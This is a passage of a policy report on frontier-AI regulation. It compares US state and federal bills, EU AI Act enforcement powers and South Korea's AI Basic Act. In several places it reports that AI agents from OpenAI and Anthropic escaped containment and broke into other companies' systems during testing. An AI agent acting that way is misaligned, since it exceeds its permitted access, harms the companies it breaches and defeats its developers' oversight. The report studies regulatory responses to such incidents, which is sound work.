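| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |

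Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315, and the main federal bill's sponsors group it with the California and New York laws. These state laws have national effects because a developer in San Francisco writes one safety framework and releases the same model in all 50 states, so customers in Texas can also read the framework published for California.

But the laws in the table mainly require companies to write their own rules and follow them. Neither state can order a developer to hand over a model for testing before release, and neither can Britain. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was much more forceful than anything California could do under SB 53.

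The White House has tried to stop more states from joining them. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, White House officials wrote to a Republican leader in the state Senate that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still went on to beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

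### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. They divided it into smaller bills so that fewer House committees would have to consider each one. The rules on frontier safety became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 of the smaller bills had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

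The bill would place more duties on developers as they grow. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, with dollar amounts measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
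| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass through a yearly audit, register, report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed body to assess its safety continuously |

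California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little escapes them. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by also counting what a company spends. The laboratory would be a large developer once it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is more of a problem because the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official, could raise it but not lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

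The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework. A weak framework is easy to follow, so the largest companies would also need an independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This resembles California's SB 813, a bill introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, under which private bodies designated by the state would certify AI developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

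How well this works depends on the standard that verifiers apply and on their independence. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely about whether a model meets that standard, because nobody knows how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a thousand deaths. The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which gives verifiers a commercial reason to be lenient. The government could revoke a verifier's licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. For the yearly audit, the bill text from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also prohibits financial interests between company and auditor, and payments that depend on the result.

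The penalties are heavier than California's, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company like Marlow, with annual revenue of €10 billion, could owe $30 million for a violation that lasted a month. If Marlow had also spent enough to reach the top tier, it would have to give a verifier access to its records, staff and systems. It could still turn away the government's own testers, as it did in the earlier example.

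### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state law in the table gives anyone this power. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

After a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. A developer that violated an order could be fined up to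 $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

Internal use matters because the summer's break-ins happened during testing, before any release. But "imminent" is a strict requirement. If a verifier found that a company's safeguards were deteriorating and would probably fail within a year, the Secretary could not yet issue an order. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push a company to fix gaps in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

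### Mandatory review before release

The American AI Security Act is simpler and stricter. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations to release the model.

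If Marlow refused this test, it could not lawfully release its model. In practice the bill would create a kind of licence, although a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. That exception would protect companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA had too many others to test.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about weapons, since testers need to know which information is secret and dangerous to recognise it in a model's answers. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would probably be better at judging a company's day-to-day risk management. Congress could adopt both approaches, because the FRONTIER Act concerns a company's safety management and the other bill concerns a particular model.

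Other members of Congress want to go further or take a different approach. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

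### Should federal law replace state law?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also prohibit states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can prevent them from imposing stricter rules.

The White House argued in March 2026 that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

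The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

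Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that restricting state lawmakers "would be a generational mistake". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. A federal ceiling is also risky when the technology changes quickly, because no state could fill the gap if Congress set a weak standard and then failed to update it.

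The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strong for rules on the use of AI, where a small business might have to follow different laws on hiring software in each state. It is much weaker for frontier safety. The California and New York laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They require similar documents, so a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. This would not work if one state required a safeguard that the other prohibited, but the two laws do not conflict in this way.

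Supporters of preemption have gradually had to offer more in return for it:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
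- The June 2026 draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it added federal duties and audits.
- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, narrowed the freeze to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

Trump's December order could not repeal any state law, since only Congress or the courts can displace one. But its threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline to identify onerous state laws.

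The sponsors of the federal bill answered some of the objections by letting state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue over violations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that with several enforcers the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This would help if a future administration lost interest in enforcing the law, but it would not help a state that wanted a stronger rule.

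On November 19 Trahan conceded the main point, releasing an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act's preemption so that federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. Politico reported that she was also expanding incident reporting and adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

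### What the November election changes

Trahan could do without her co-author because of the midterm elections on 3 November. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and will control both chambers from January 2027. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice.

The new Democratic majorities could pass a bill in the House but could not make it law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", not a federal floor that allows stricter state laws.

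A deal is still possible because Democrats want binding safety rules, which need Trump's signature, and Trump and the industry want limits on state laws, which need Democratic votes. The election has strengthened the Democrats' position. They will hold 30 governorships, after winning six from Republicans, and have taken full control of six more states. If Congress does nothing, companies will probably face more state laws, so they have a reason to accept a stronger federal bill than they would have in June.

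Democratic committee chairs will be able to investigate without the president's agreement and subpoena executives and officials. Democrats have said they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could also try to obtain the confidential review framework that advocacy groups asked Trump to publish.

### Speed and continuity

The export letter is the best evidence for leaving frontier AI to the executive. Officials learned of a possible danger and got the models taken offline, while Congress had only a draft bill and California had no power to suspend them. An executive can also correct itself quickly. Commerce relaxed its restrictions after two weeks and withdrew them four days later, whereas amending a statute would have taken much longer.

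But the same speed meant that Anthropic had no hearing before the letter took effect, and its customers had no warning. The Institute for Law & AI argues that using powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, is a serious problem that legislation should fix. Developers also find it hard to prepare for the rules because the test that identifies a covered model is classified, the framework is confidential, and the letter to Anthropic set no general threshold that other companies could apply to their own models. As a modest improvement, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the export-control list.

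The greater weakness is that the next president could quickly end the present arrangements, as could this one if he changes his mind. Biden's reporting requirement ended in a day, and companies that had built systems to comply with it no longer had to report anything. Mint's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, an opinion article from December 2025, uses this example to argue that government by executive order creates instability for business and the public. A statute is harder to undo, because repealing it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature.

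The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders show that a law can keep much of the speed, since the Secretary could act on a preliminary finding and hold the hearing afterwards. However, such a law might not replace the older powers. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce based its June letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and did not claim that a catastrophe was imminent. Commerce could therefore argue that the Act would not prevent it from sending the same letter again.

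## What can the European Commission compel AI developers to do?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from an AI developer, examine its models, require changes, take a model off the EU market and fine the developer. Legislators wrote these powers specifically for AI models, whereas US officials stretched export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. By early December the Commission was known to have used only its power to demand documents, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

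### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

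A developer must determine for itself whether its model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold above which Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it is developing such a model. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used, but the Commission can reject the argument.

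When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it considers such things as the model's test results and number of business users. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it on AI.

### The duties of model developers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk.

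Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

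According to Help Net Security, the main dangers that the Commission expects these providers to address include help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, cyber attacks, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. But Article 55 does not set an acceptable level for any of these risks.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this last chapter writes a framework that defines the risks it will accept, and then reports to the AI Office on each model. The company still chooses its own thresholds, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the AI Office sees its reasoning, and the Commission can fine the company if its measures fall short of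 Article 55.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta therefore has to prove its compliance another way.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice are still subject to scrutiny, and signing may even make the Commission's work easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission can more easily check whether a company did this after its agents broke into other companies' systems than argue about what "mitigate" means in Article 55 of the AI Act.

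### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers over model providers form a rough sequence, although it does not have to go through every stage in every case.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | State the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline | Requests to more than 30 companies, with further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
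| 92 | Get access to a model and evaluate it | The information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk | None announced |
| 93 | Require compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | For safeguards, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern | None announced |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently | None |

An investigation can start with an alarm from the Scientific Panel or a request from a national regulator. A business that builds on a model can also complain about the provider under Article 89, as Mondaq explains. Whistleblowers in the industry can use the Commission's confidential reporting tool, according to KIRO 7.

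Providers of general-purpose AI models must comply with what Articles 91 and 93 call a "request". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds for a fine include failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model. To evaluate a model under Article 92, the AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the interface that software developers use, or for deeper access, including to source code.

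Before requiring a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer a remedy. The most severe measure, withdrawal, applies only to the EU market, so the provider could keep selling the model in the United States.

When the Act was new, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission could not directly interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises, though it can do both under the EU's laws on online platforms. Article 75a, added later, allows both, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not for models. ChatGPT is one of these systems, because OpenAI built both the chatbot and the models behind it. To question OpenAI's engineers, the Commission might therefore have to investigate ChatGPT.

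### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a model provider is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = max(3% of worldwide annual turnover, €15 million)

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which is the maximum because it exceeds €15 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level the maximum stays at €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

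These figures are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The maximum is the same for ignoring a request as for breaking a safety duty. A company that expects an honest answer to prove a serious breach may therefore see little risk in not answering, unless the Commission follows up by examining the model.

### What the Commission has done since August

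Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before telling the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

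One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

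In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the Commission's approach to October.

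Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a later date. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. The two requests may have been sent in October and November, which would fit both accounts, or they may have been the general request in August and the specific one in November.

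Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which would limit what the Commission could learn by using its legal power to demand information.

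On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Anthropic et OpenAI font l'objet d'enquêtes officielles de l'UE*). A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to the latest confirmed information, the Commission is still gathering evidence and has not accused either company of a breach.

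Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the requests have already produced information that voluntary cooperation had not. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, argues that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### What national authorities do

*Article 88* gives only the Commission the power to enforce the duties of model providers, and the Commission must entrust that power to the AI Office. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

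On 17 June 2026, Ireland's government published a bill to organise its share of the work. The bill would set up an AI Office of Ireland, with a very different role from the Commission's similarly named office. It would coordinate the country's regulators, keep a national register of AI and run regulatory sandboxes. A second Mondaq article describes the office's influence as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational", because the bill leaves investigation and enforcement to existing sector regulators.

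Those regulators' officers could enter premises, take samples under a cover identity and, in some circumstances, demand source code. An independent adjudicator would usually decide whether a company had broken the law, and a fine would take effect only once the High Court confirmed it. The Central Bank of Ireland would handle cases against financial firms under its own procedure.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, a body that can enforce the rules on products. Ireland's AI Office would be the contact point, but the published bill drops an earlier plan to make it such an authority. As drafted, the bill would therefore put Ireland in breach of the Act.

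Suppose a bank in Dublin uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system treats some applicants unfairly. The Central Bank of Ireland could investigate the bank. If the unfairness came from a general-purpose model made by an American developer, the Central Bank could not enforce the developer's duties, but it could ask the Commission to use its powers.

Credit scoring and recruitment are among the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and most of the rules for such systems do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Meanwhile, national authorities can enforce the Act's bans, including the one on nudification tools, and its transparency rules. Since August, for example, chatbots have had to tell people that they are not human.

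The EU will therefore be able to enforce its rules for model developers well over a year before its rules for most high-risk uses. Britain, by contrast, starts with the use of AI and leaves developers until later.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission announced 38 more staff in July. Yet in October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express put the total at around 125. The two counts may define staff differently, but neither is large for an office that has to oversee every provider of general-purpose models as well as many AI systems.

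Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the office's staffing falls far short of what the risks require. He also wants it to have operational independence and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the office needs far more people and technical expertise.

The Commission can get outside help from the Scientific Panel, which includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and members with expertise in cyber attacks and in testing models. But most of them work in academia, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research organisation, suggests that the office could also concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. Forty safety specialists might manage that if they did not also have to chase dozens of smaller companies for summaries of their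 training data.

### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The legal dispute over testing could decide the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so if the exception covers the models involved, the companies can argue that Article 55 did not apply to them.

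Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, centred on the moment when a company puts a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers before then. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and that this leaves Europeans unprotected.

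The Commission rejects this, but its officials have given different explanations:

- In September the Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".
- In October its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.
- An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

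Under the September explanation, a developer with careless security could break the law even if no model escaped. Under the official's version, that carelessness would be a breach only after something had gone wrong.

The broader reading has some support in the text. Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development, and a developer has to notify the Commission while it is still building the model. Both provisions would be odd if the Act did not apply to unreleased models at all. The official's narrower version is harder to find in the Act, because placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is not supplying anything.

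The Commission may be able to avoid this argument in some cases. The exception covers models before they reach the market, so a developer that was testing a model it already sold could not easily rely on it. Virkkunen's question about which models were involved is therefore important. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

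The timing may also make it harder to fine the companies. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and both companies disclosed their break-ins in July. The companies could argue that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that the duty already existed and only the means of enforcing it was new. It could also base a fine on any duty they failed to meet after 2 August.

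Even if the Commission wins these arguments, its strongest measure, withdrawing a model from the market, may not help much, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Pandit adds that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He thinks regulators should clarify what safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Cutting off access would have been more useful in the summer than a ban on sales.

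### Will the Commission act against American companies?

Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government objects to European penalties on American companies. In July the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An EU official told AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

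The Google fine is also evidence on the other side, since the Commission imposed it despite years of American complaints. But Google was not going to withdraw its search engine from Europe, whereas an AI developer can release its newest model elsewhere first. The US government can also restrict access to that model, as it showed with its export controls in June. AFP reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after those controls.

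Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement, which end by about the beginning of February, to set the tone for years. Before August, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the whole system's credibility depends on penalties where they are appropriate. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be an early sign that the Commission is willing to risk a dispute, although it could still end them without a fine.

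### Do EU rules change models sold elsewhere?

Supporters of the Act hoped it would influence AI far beyond Europe, as the EU's data-protection law did for privacy. Companies rebuilt their systems for handling personal data to meet that law, and then had little reason to run weaker ones in other countries. Lawyers call this the Brussels Effect.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sets out the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give fuller documents and risk assessments only to its European customers. Most of the developer's costs come from building the model, so a second set of paperwork adds little expense. On this view, the EU AI Act gives Europeans more information about a model but does not change the model.

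The counterargument is that companies that sign the Code of Practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Each argument fits a different part of the Act. The documents that Article 53 requires are easy to keep for one market. The requirements of Article 55 are harder to limit to one market, because a developer that protects its model weights against theft or removes dangerous material from its training data does so for customers in every country. But some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, can run separately from the model, so a company could switch them on for European users only.

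A developer can also avoid the choice by not selling a model in Europe. It would then lose a large market, so it is more likely to delay a release than to withhold the model permanently. Even a short delay could matter for cyber security, since European companies would have to defend themselves without the newest tools.

Other governments have not copied the Act's central duty. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Anton Leicht, a critic whose argument they discuss, doubts that the EU can do much for the rest of the world. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI.

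Leicht's criticism would be strongest if the Commission never did more than send questions, but it does not show that the Act has had no effect abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic have already had to explain to a European regulator how they contain and test their models, and any improvement they make to containment would also protect companies outside Europe.

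## How binding are the AI laws of South Korea, Japan, China and other countries?

Most large economies now have some official policy on general-purpose AI, but few have made it binding on the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues published the most detailed count in August 2026, after reviewing the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision.

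### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The sample consists of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. The researchers call them "AI middle powers" because no developer headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. This criterion excludes the United States and China. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. Britain's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

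The researchers looked for provisions in four areas:

1. Assessment of large-scale risks.
2. Evaluation of models, and verification of what companies claim about them.
3. Prohibitions, and monitoring to detect breaches.
4. Reporting of serious incidents.

The researchers counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to it. They coded each document's legal status separately from the wording of its provisions, because guidance can use the word "must" without creating a legal duty. If a full search found nothing in one of the areas, they recorded that as a finding.

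The 101 documents studied contained 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU (26) and Brazil (18) had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Britain had 12, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none of them places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were binding, and 90 allowed companies or agencies to assess themselves.

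According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. This contradicts the paper's chapter on evaluation, which counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty. Article 30 mainly concerns government support for testing and certification, and asks companies that offer high-impact AI to try to get certified first. This duty is weak and depends on how a company's AI is used rather than on how capable the model is. The abstract is therefore roughly right about strong duties, but South Korea is an exception to its absolute claim.

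The paper is a working draft, and its figures have limitations. The researchers used an AI model to help extract about four-fifths of the records, though a person checked every one. Nobody on the team read Korean well, so they relied on machine translation and outside experts for South Korea's law. They left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret, and anything adopted after 30 July 2026. The 22% figure counts minor and major provisions equally, and the study did not examine whether anyone complies with the documents' requirements.

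### South Korea's binding law and tiny fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it has three parts: transparency rules for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

South Korea's transparency rules require companies to tell people when realistic images, video or audio come from AI. For other AI-made content, an invisible label in the file is enough. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, explains that high-impact fields include nuclear safety, drinking water, healthcare and decisions on loans, and that companies in these fields must provide human oversight and a plan to protect users. But The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials applied the high-impact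 category only to fully automated systems and believed that no service in the country qualified yet, though highly autonomous cars might later.

South Korea's safety requirements for frontier developers apply only to models that meet three conditions: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially severe effect on people. The EU presumes systemic risk based on training compute alone, at 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's heaviest duties but none of South Korea's safety requirements.

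In January the South Korean government believed that no model in the world met its criteria. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so some may now meet the criteria.

A developer that does qualify may have to keep a risk-management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The law also applies to systems outside South Korea that affect the country's users or market. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act doesn't name the most catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI. How far a developer's plan must cover these risks will depend on the detailed rules and the ministry's demands.

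Article 40 lets the ministry investigate a suspected breach, demand documents, send officials to a company's premises, and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korea Herald says officials would fine a company only if it ignored an order, while The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* suggests that failing to label AI content could itself lead to a fine.

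Even defying an order to suspend a service in South Korea would cost Marlow, the imaginary developer with revenue of €10 billion a year, no more than 30 million won, which it earns in about a minute. Marlow would therefore obey such an order mainly to stay on good terms with the government and its customers there. In the EU, it could owe €300 million for refusing to let the Commission examine its model.

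Foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea, whom the ministry can contact, if they have global revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), AI sales in the country of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users there. OpenAI and Google met the criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The US International Trade Administration says a company of any size may also have to appoint one if it is fined for ignoring an order.

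For now the ministry is mostly not using these powers. It has announced a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The International Trade Administration says the grace period may not apply in exceptional cases. It cannot end before 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it. During the grace period, the ministry runs a support desk that helps companies work out whether the law applies to them.

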